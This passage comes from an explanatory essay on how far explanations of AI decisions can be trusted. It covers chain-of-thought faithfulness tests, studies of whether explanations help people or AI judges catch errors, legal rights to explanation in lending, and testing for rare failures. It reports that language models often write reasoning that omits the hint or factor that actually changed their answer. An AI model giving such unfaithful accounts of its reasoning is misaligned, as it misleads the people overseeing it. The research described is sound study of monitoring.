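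Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. On the income data, explanations misled the predictors more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues therefore think that most of the failures on this data came from difficulty in describing complicated judgements rather than from hidden social bias.

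These results do not contradict the hint experiments, because an explanation can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a language model approves loans for applicants earning well over £30,000, refuses those earning well under it, and follows a manager's note in borderline cases. It approves someone on £30,000 because of such a note, but explains that the income was high enough. This explanation is unfaithful in a hint experiment, since it leaves out the note that changed the decision, but counts as faithful in a prediction test, since it helps an observer predict that an applicant on £40,000 would also get a loan. An explanation that mentioned only the note would give the deciding reason for this applicant but would not help an observer predict decisions about applicants without notes.

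### Comparing the written reasoning with the computation

Neither test shows whether one particular chain of thought matches the computation behind it. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, developed a program that tries to find out:

1. In each sentence of the reasoning, it picks a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
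2. It traces a small attribution graph for these tokens. A neural network condenses the graph into a list of numbers that represents the computation behind the sentence.
3. It averages the model's activations over the whole sentence to get another list of numbers, which represents the sentence's content.
4. It links the sentences by order and similarity, once using the computation lists and once using the content lists, and measures how much the two structures differ.
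5. It flags the reasoning as unfaithful if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The program judged reasoning by Llama 3.1 correctly 69% of the time for logic questions and 77–78% of the time for questions on facts, mathematics and biology. A language model that judged only the text was right 53–74% of the time. Choosing a few tokens per sentence reduced the number of tokens the program had to trace by over 60%, but the program still needs full access to the model whose reasoning it judges.

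"Right" here means that the program agreed with human labels from *FaithCoT-Bench*. Its two annotators could not observe the model's internal reasoning either, so they judged from signs in the text, such as skipped steps or one-sided explanations. They labelled about two thirds of the reasoning faithful, so a program that always answered "faithful" would be right about 67% of the time on the whole collection. The new program's training also used these labels, making the measured difference small for reasoning labelled faithful and large for the rest. A high score may therefore show that activations help predict what human readers find suspicious, but it does not establish that the program detects when a model computed something other than what it wrote.

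### Using a model's account of itself

A model's explanation is most useful as a hypothesis to test. If a lender's language model writes that it refused an applicant because of three recent credit inquiries, the lender can delete the inquiries and rerun the application several times. If the refusals stop, the inquiries mattered for this applicant, however the model came to mention them. If they continue, the explanation was false or left out another sufficient reason. The lender can also use explanations to predict decisions about similar applicants, after measuring how much the explanations improve its predictions. Mayne and colleagues caution that their measure of this improvement is an average and may not give enough assurance where a single failure would be serious.

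A chain of thought is likely to be more informative when the model needs it to do the task. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares it to a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning. A model that can't solve a long problem in its activations alone has to write down some of the steps it depends on. A yes-or-no loan decision may not require written steps, so a chain of thought may be less informative there.

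A model's stated reasoning is also better evidence about the factors it mentions than about those it omits. If the reasoning refers to a leaked answer, an auditor can check that specific reference. But the absence of any mention of an applicant's age is weak evidence that age played no part, because the models in Young's test didn't mention the hint in 10–60% of the cases where it had changed their answer.

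## Do explanations help people notice a model's mistakes?

A bank or hospital can have a person make the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation. This works as a safeguard only if the person overrules the model mostly when it is wrong. Explanations should help people do this. For example, a loan officer who reads that the model recommended refusing a loan because of a missed payment, and knows the payment was wrongly recorded as missed, has a reason to overrule the model. To test whether explanations help in practice, researchers show people the same predictions with and without explanations and compare their decisions.

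### A readable model and a biased one

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that predicted each price as a weighted sum of its inputs. In the first experiment, some of the 1,250 participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two inputs or eight. Another group had no model.

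People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable model without its weights, although copying the model would have made them more accurate. Participants also estimated the price of an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the group without any model made the best estimates.

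The researchers suspected that people were too overloaded by the numbers to notice the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, half saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, seeing the weights kept people who didn't get the message closer to the model's bad prices, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Seeing the weights made no significant difference among people who got the message. It also did no harm in the third experiment, where people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model.

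Those participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and experts might do better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three causes was. Some of the AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the team had deliberately biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

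| What clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy without AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore doesn't rule out a useful effect, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

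The heatmaps contained a visible clue to the model's mistake. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, reports that they highlighted irrelevant things such as low bone density in patients over 80. But to use that clue, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, work out that it stood for age, and conclude that the prediction was worthless.

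### Faults that nobody suspects

Finding such a fault is even harder for someone who doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on visual cues unrelated to the task. In one case they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to use the tag when estimating bone age.

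An attribution map can't highlight the tag on an X-ray that doesn't have one, so a developer who checks only such images will probably find nothing. On X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's maps highlighted it, but the maps for a sound model that ignored the tag also partly highlighted it. The team compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The faulty model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, and the sound model's scored 0.46 to 0.61. A developer looking at one map would have trouble telling a real fault from a false alarm.

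The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been told that the model might rely on irrelevant signs. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
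|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people without a warning more doubtful about the faulty model, but their ratings only reached the middle of the scale. Only people who had both the warning and the concept test rated the model unfavorably. That test measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, so someone has to think of the tag before they can test for it.

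In an older experiment, explanations did help. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, deliberately trained a poor model to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the model before seeing LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as something the model might be using rose from 12 to 25. The snow was present in the test photographs and easy to recognise. Adebayo and colleagues found the methods least reliable for a blurred background, which is much harder to see in a map.

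*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of their conclusion, using a different measure to argue that some methods may reveal unsuspected patterns. But that measure grades the explanations, and people may miss a difference that a program can detect.

### Trials and meta-analyses since 2025

The newer evidence mostly confirms that explanations add little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks, with 7,706 participants. People who had explanations as well as AI predictions did 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had only the predictions (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores on a task have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that is less than one point. The gain was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which could have been chance, and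 0.28 in those with the highest risk. The type of explanation (attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

Explanations also seem to add little to AI advice for doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not significant. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports on 86 intensive-care doctors who chose doses of two drugs. AI suggestions with explanations changed their prescriptions no more than suggestions alone. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced them, which is a reason to distrust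 studies that only ask users for their opinion.

Explanations can improve people's accuracy without helping them spot the AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. If both changes are real and the AI is right 80% of the time, explanations raise overall accuracy by about 3.3 points (0.8 × 4.7 − 0.2 × 2.3), even though people catch no more errors. A trial that uses mostly correct advice will therefore tend to favour explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so its positive result doesn't show whether explanations help people notice errors.

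Language models can write fluent reasons for any answer, which may make this problem worse. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. All saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time, and three quarters also saw its explanations, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants' accuracy was about the same in every group. Those who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than those who saw only the predictions, by about 0.45 standard deviations. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that reliance had risen at least as much on wrong predictions as on correct ones, which would explain why following a fairly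 accurate AI more often did not help.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also reading an explanation, yet the explanation raised their confidence.

Explanations can also mislead an AI used as the checker. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that graded answers to questions. Adding a plain justification lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, about as much as adding text written to persuade. The models accepted 36–39% of the answers they had called definitely incorrect when a plausible explanation came with them, but only 10% when the added text offered no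 support. So the content of the explanations misled the models, rather than the mere presence of more text.

### When an explanation did expose a fault

The best-known case of an explanation revealing a model's mistake comes from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network performed best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for a weighted sum. But another model, made of readable rules, included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent these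 patients home. The researchers decided not to use the neural network. It had probably learned the same pattern, and although they could have corrected for asthma, they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and co-authors returned to these data, which covered more than 14,000 patients, with a model that was both accurate and readable:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

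The model learns a separate curve for each input variable, plus a few terms for pairs of variables, and adds up the results. A doctor can view each curve as a graph. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, as did those for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque ones, and an expert could repair it by deleting or redrawing the asthma graph.

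*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a similar model, which predicted deaths in intensive care and treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. The sign was accurate in the hospital's records but would mislead doctors if visiting habits changed. DeGrave and co-authors used attribution maps and artificially altered images to examine models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and found that the models relied partly on marks outside the lungs.

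In all of these cases, someone was looking for general faults in what the model had learned and had time to do it, whereas the participants in most experiments were deciding one case after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' own work shows how much this difference matters. They designed their misleading apartments by reading the model's weights and seeing that it overvalued extra bathrooms, so they could predict where the model would fail from the same numbers that distracted their participants.

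Expert knowledge also helped people notice the asthma rule, because the rule contradicted what every doctor knows. A rule that exaggerated a real risk would have been easier to miss. Successes like these are weak evidence of how often inspection works, since nobody can count the dangerous rules that readers overlooked. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by whether it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made, and these successes meet that standard.

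Explanations of single decisions can also help when people can check them against material in front of them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations by a language model raised the rate at which people recovered from the AI's errors on LSAT questions from 27.5% to 47.5%. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find the faulty step in an argument. In fact-checking, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations quoting the relevant evidence did not make people rely more on wrong advice, whereas earlier studies had found that general summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. The paper warns that selectively quoted evidence could still be very persuasive.

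Heatmaps can work the same way. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes factory workers who inspected electronic products and radiologists who looked for lung lesions. With heatmaps, the workers did 7.7 percentage points better than with AI predictions alone, and the radiologists 4.7 points better. A worker can check the marked spot for a defect, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour's trial had to infer from a highlighted bone that the model was using the patient's age.

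People may also need to learn from experience when to trust a model. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies, comparing people who worked with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When people got explanations but weren't told the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got explanations and were told the right answers, it did better by 0.3, though the confidence interval included zero and only 24 of the 370 results came from this group. None of the studies deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between them could be responsible. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't improve accuracy, though 20 decisions may be too few to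 learn from. Learning from feedback is harder for loan officers, because a default can take months to appear and they rarely find out whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

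## What explanation is owed to the person a decision affects?

Loan officers and doctors read explanations to help them decide well, but applicants and patients want them for other reasons. Someone refused a loan may want to know what caused the refusal, whether the lender was right to decide that way, or how to get a different result.

Suppose a lender refuses a trainee doctor a £10,000 loan because the doctor moved house three times in two years. The lender can establish this by changing the number of moves and running the model again, but that doesn't explain why moving should count against anyone. The lender's justification may be that, among its past borrowers, those who moved often defaulted more. The doctor could reply that hospitals make trainees move. Neither the cause nor the justification shows the doctor what to do next. If one of the moves was recorded by mistake, the doctor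 can contest the refusal. If the model would approve £8,000, the doctor can ask for less and get a loan without learning that the moves mattered.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes what causes a decision from what justifies it. Some rules are too complicated for people to follow, while others are easy to follow but make no intuitive sense. Describing the second kind more clearly doesn't help. People who learn that missed payments lowered a score supply the justification without noticing, because they already know why missed payments matter to a lender. They can't do the same when the reason is house moves. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document why a model has the rules it has, including which data they chose and what they trained it to predict. House moves could be a proxy for ethnicity, in which case a lender could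 not justify using them by accuracy alone.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them for "informed self-advocacy", her term for being able to put one's interests to a decision-maker and plan around its rules. This matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. The right covers both normative explanations, which justify the institution's rules, and causal explanations, which show how the rules led to the result. The trainee doctor would be entitled to both.

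Vredenburgh's argument assumes that explanations are necessary to protect this interest and that the burden of providing them is tolerable. *No right to an explanation*, by Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, there is no such right. One objection to Vredenburgh is that a good appeals body could correct mistakes without telling applicants anything about the model. That might work for errors the body can find by itself. But often only the applicant knows that a recorded move never happened, and an applicant who doesn't know that moves counted has no reason to mention it.

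A more practical worry is that applicants won't understand the explanation they get. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites an argument by Grote and Paulo that reading algorithmic explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which most people lack. This argument works better against sending applicants tables of SHAP values than against giving any explanation. Few people need statistics to understand that a lender counted three house moves, and an adviser can help with anything harder.

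### Reliability in place of reasons

Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London cites aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and lithium, whose effect on mood is still poorly understood. Convincing theories have also led doctors to use treatments that did not help. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, it is a mistake to prefer an explainable model to a more accurate one. He would instead require developers to test a model thoroughly for a specific task, and doctors to use it only for that task.

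The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk of dying looks like a counterexample, because its predictions were accurate but dangerous to act on. On London's view, however, the hospital would have been using the model for an untested task. The researchers had tested how well it predicted deaths under existing care, and sending patients home would have changed that care. This is a fair reply, but the researchers noticed the difference because of a rule they could read.

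Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed a similar position in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque model's result if the process that produced it is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from formal checks of the software, tests of whether results survive small changes in assumptions, the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They doubt that transparency could replace this evidence, since someone would still have to show that the transparent procedure was a good one. But they hold that a reliable result does not settle what a doctor should do. For example, an accurate forecast of survival after surgery does not show whether the patient wants the operation.

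Reliability is a weaker substitute for explanation in lending than in medicine. A hospital can follow up all the patients in a trial, but a lender seldom learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has the least evidence of reliability for the people asking for an explanation. Doctors and patients also usually want the same outcome, while a lender can profit from a rule that treats some good borrowers badly. Finally, high average accuracy doesn't help an applicant whose own file contains a mistake.

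### Should machines meet a stricter standard than people?

A human loan officer can't fully explain a decision either, as John Zerilli and co-authors point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). We accept reasons from a judge that refer to beliefs and aims, without asking what happened in the judge's brain, even though people have limited insight into how they reach decisions. The paper argues that we should expect about the same kind of reasons for algorithmic decisions, and that demands for much more rest partly on an exaggerated idea of how transparent people are.

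Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in a 2022 reply, arguing that algorithms should sometimes meet a higher standard of transparency than people. They apply this to automated driving. Suppose a self-driving car hits a lorry because its software classified the lorry as open sky. We would accept that kind of explanation from a driver who had misjudged what they saw. But the manufacturer needs to know what in the design produced the error, because every car with the same software may repeat it.

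This reply justifies asking developers for more, but it doesn't show that each applicant needs a description of the design. A better reason for giving applicants more is that a lender can rerun a model with one item changed, whereas a loan officer can only guess how they would have decided. When rerunning the model is easy, the loan officer's inability to do the same is a poor reason to withhold the result.

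### What the law requires in December 2026

European law sets stricter rules for automated decisions than for human ones. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can contest certain important decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

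The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided what Article 15 requires in the case of an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores that would let her check its explanation.

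The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recognised a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must be clear enough for the person to understand which of their data the firm used and to contest the result. The firm must explain the decision even if its model is complicated, and giving a formula alone is not enough. For a credit profile, a national court could find it enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

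In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the parts of Article 22 that govern when automated decisions are allowed. The right to contest those decisions is in a separate paragraph.

The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions people make with a model's help. The right, set out in *Article 86* (the European Commission's consolidated text), applies to listed high-risk systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness. People who believe a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right to have limited practical effect, partly because it overlaps with the GDPR.

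It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which on the wording of the Act has applied since August 2026, but it did postpone the provision that classifies systems as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that the right covers no system before December 2027. Under another amended article, the Act will apply to systems already in use on 2 December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. An applicant refused on the basis of an older model's output might therefore have to rely on the GDPR for years.

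In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024) restated in a circular that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. In an earlier circular, reported by ABA Banking Journal (2022), it told lenders that using a model "too complicated or opaque to understand" was no excuse for failing to give them. But according to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The trainee doctor would learn that the house moves counted against the application, but might not learn why.

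The CFPB's guidance has changed more than the duty itself, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. The bureau's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both circulars along with 65 other documents, without disputing their content. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau restated the duty in May 2026 as Circular 2026-03, but this may be a mix-up, because the number and content are so close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03.

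Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, none of them to the notice of reasons. One removed the provisions that supported claims against rules that look neutral but have much worse effects on a protected group. Such claims could force a lender to show a business need for a rule. American applicants can still ask why they were refused, but they have lost one way of making the lender justify the refusal.

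### Which duties attributions and counterfactuals can meet

| Duty | Attributions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: how the lender used the person's data, clearly enough to contest the result | Can show which data mattered, but not reliably what would have changed the result | May be enough for a credit profile, though one example can leave out most of the data used |
| AI Act, Article 86: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Can help identify the main elements | Can show that an element was decisive |
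| US Regulation B: the principal reasons, from factors actually scored | Suit a ranked list of reasons | The smallest change may not involve a principal reason |

Neither method shows what role the system played in the decision, which Article 86 requires the lender to explain. The lender has to say whether a person reviewed the score and whether that person could overrule it.

Attributions fit the American duty well because they work much like two methods of choosing reasons that the commentary accepts. The lender can list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for people who only just passed. For a plain weighted sum with independent factors, the first method ranks factors in the same order as SHAP does with all applicants as the comparison group. The second compares the applicant with people near the threshold,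 which is close to what Shanklin and colleagues recommended. Neither method solves the problem they found with factors that interact.

A counterfactual is almost exactly what the CJEU suggested. But the judges let the national court decide whether one would be enough, and they also required that people be able to understand which of their data the firm used. A letter saying only that a higher income would have changed the decision doesn't tell the person that the model also used house moves. Adding a list of the data used would provide much of the missing information.

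### What it takes to overturn a decision

An applicant may receive the explanation they are owed and still lack grounds for a successful challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better result. Counterfactuals are a natural tool for recourse, which takes the decision as correct, but someone who contests a refusal has to show that it was wrong.

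A loan refusal can be wrong because the lender misjudged the evidence or because the applicant would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. If an applicant's accurate data imply a 95% chance but the model estimates 85%, the lender has misjudged the evidence. If the data do imply 85%, the refusal follows the lender's policy, even though the applicant might have repaid.

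An explanation can make either kind of mistake look likely without establishing it. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender would have approved an otherwise identical applicant who earned £200 more. If two such similar people should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. Or suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan raises the score, which seems backwards. If larger loans are riskier and LIME's weighted sum fits the model closely enough, the model must be inaccurate for some cases near the applicant, but correcting the inaccuracy might still leave this applicant below the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar result for anchors. In each case, the applicant can show at most that the model makes an error somewhere near their case, and almost every model makes some errors.

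*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations cannot support genuine contestation, because they have no formal relationship to the process that produced the output. This is too strong, since a counterfactual reports the result of running the actual model, and an inspector with access can check it. But even an accurate description of the model's behaviour doesn't show what the right decision would have been.

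Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could support a challenge to a decision. The first is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender retrains its model 20 times with different random starting points, and 13 versions refuse the applicant while 7 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 7 of the 20 versions are wrong, so a version picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this person. They argue that the applicant then has grounds to contest the refusal, unless the lender has a reason to prefer its own version.

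This seems a better argument for a second look than for automatic reversal. Most of the versions would still reject the application, the 35% would be the same if the lender had approved the loan, and the theorem doesn't determine how much disagreement is too much. Agreement wouldn't prove the decision correct either, since all 20 versions may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

Incorrect data make a much stronger case. If an applicant earns £46,000 but the lender recorded £30,000, the lender can enter the right figure and run the model again. If the model now approves the loan, the lender can't defend the refusal without questioning its own model. An explanation is useful here because an applicant who is told that £45,000 would have been enough can see that the error probably mattered. If the lender had suggested a smaller loan instead, the applicant might never have checked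 the income figure. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the data held on them and to be able to try a limited number of alternative inputs.

The last kind is relevant evidence that the model never received. A student accused of cheating with AI can produce handwritten notes and the essay's version history, and the trainee doctor can produce a letter from the hospital explaining the moves. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that additional information never makes an ideal predictor less accurate on average. A real lender has no ideal predictor, so a person has to judge how much weight to give the letter, knowing that applicants will submit only evidence that helps them.

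Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some claim to all of this. The claim is firmest for incorrect data, because the right of access lets people check their data, and for new evidence, because Article 22 lets them express their point of view and get a person to intervene. Letting people try alternative inputs goes somewhat beyond what the CJEU described, and its judgment does not require lenders to train rival models. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that their proposals would cost lenders money and might expose trade secrets, but reply that a lender unable to support a real challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

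## What can tests say about failures too rare to appear in them?

An applicant can contest a bad decision only after the lender has made it. To prevent such decisions, the lender needs to know before using a model how often it will fail. Testing measures this well when failures are as common as loan defaults. The most severe failures are usually much rarer and may not appear in a test. A developer who runs 1,000 tests without a failure learns less about the model than it may seem.

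### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose every test has the same unknown probability p of failing, and the tests are independent. The probability that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

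p ≈ 3/n

If a developer runs n tests and sees no failures, 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At any higher rate, the developer would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon's true complication rate could still be 3%.

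After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If people then use the model 10 million times, the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses would take 30 million tests without a failure.

Even this bound depends on having independent tests that resemble later use. A thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a thousand separate tests. If later inputs differ from the tested ones, which researchers call distribution shift, the bound may not hold.

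### What aircraft engineers found

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for critical aircraft systems. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

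In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. A system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

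Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten the required testing time enough. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as researchers removed its bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithm of these rates and extended it to the rate required for flight. By this estimate, the program would reach that rate after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

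Littlewood and Strigini asked what to expect from a system that has never failed. For an observer who starts with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing, after t₀ clean hours, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore 50%. If we count uses instead of hours, a system that has passed all of its 1,000 tests has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of then completing 10 million uses without a failure.

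An observer with good reasons to trust the system can be more optimistic, but the reasons have to be very strong. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and concludes that it has even odds of running for a million without failing must have more or less believed that before the test. A developer's record adds only a little support. If ten earlier products built by the same method all turned out well, the same kind of calculation gives the next one a 92% chance of doing so. A second, independently written program can serve as a backup, but experiments found that such programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

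Computing has become much cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that engineers could now run very large simulated tests, so it mattered more whether the test equipment, and the program that decides which answers are right, could be trusted. Developers of language models face the same problem. They can run millions of prompts, but another model usually has to judge the answers, and a clean run means little if that model misses the failure in question.

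### Extrapolating from near misses

Recording only whether each test passed or failed throws away useful information. A language model usually picks each token at random according to probabilities it computes, so the same question can get a good answer 9,999 times and a bad one once. Suppose a shop worries that its chatbot will promise customers a refund the shop doesn't offer. Some questions may be much more likely than others to produce this promise, even if none did in the test.

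Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast how bad the worst input will be among far more inputs than anyone has tested:

1. For each test input, they estimate the probability p of the bad output. They either run the model many times or, if the bad output is one fixed sentence, calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities.
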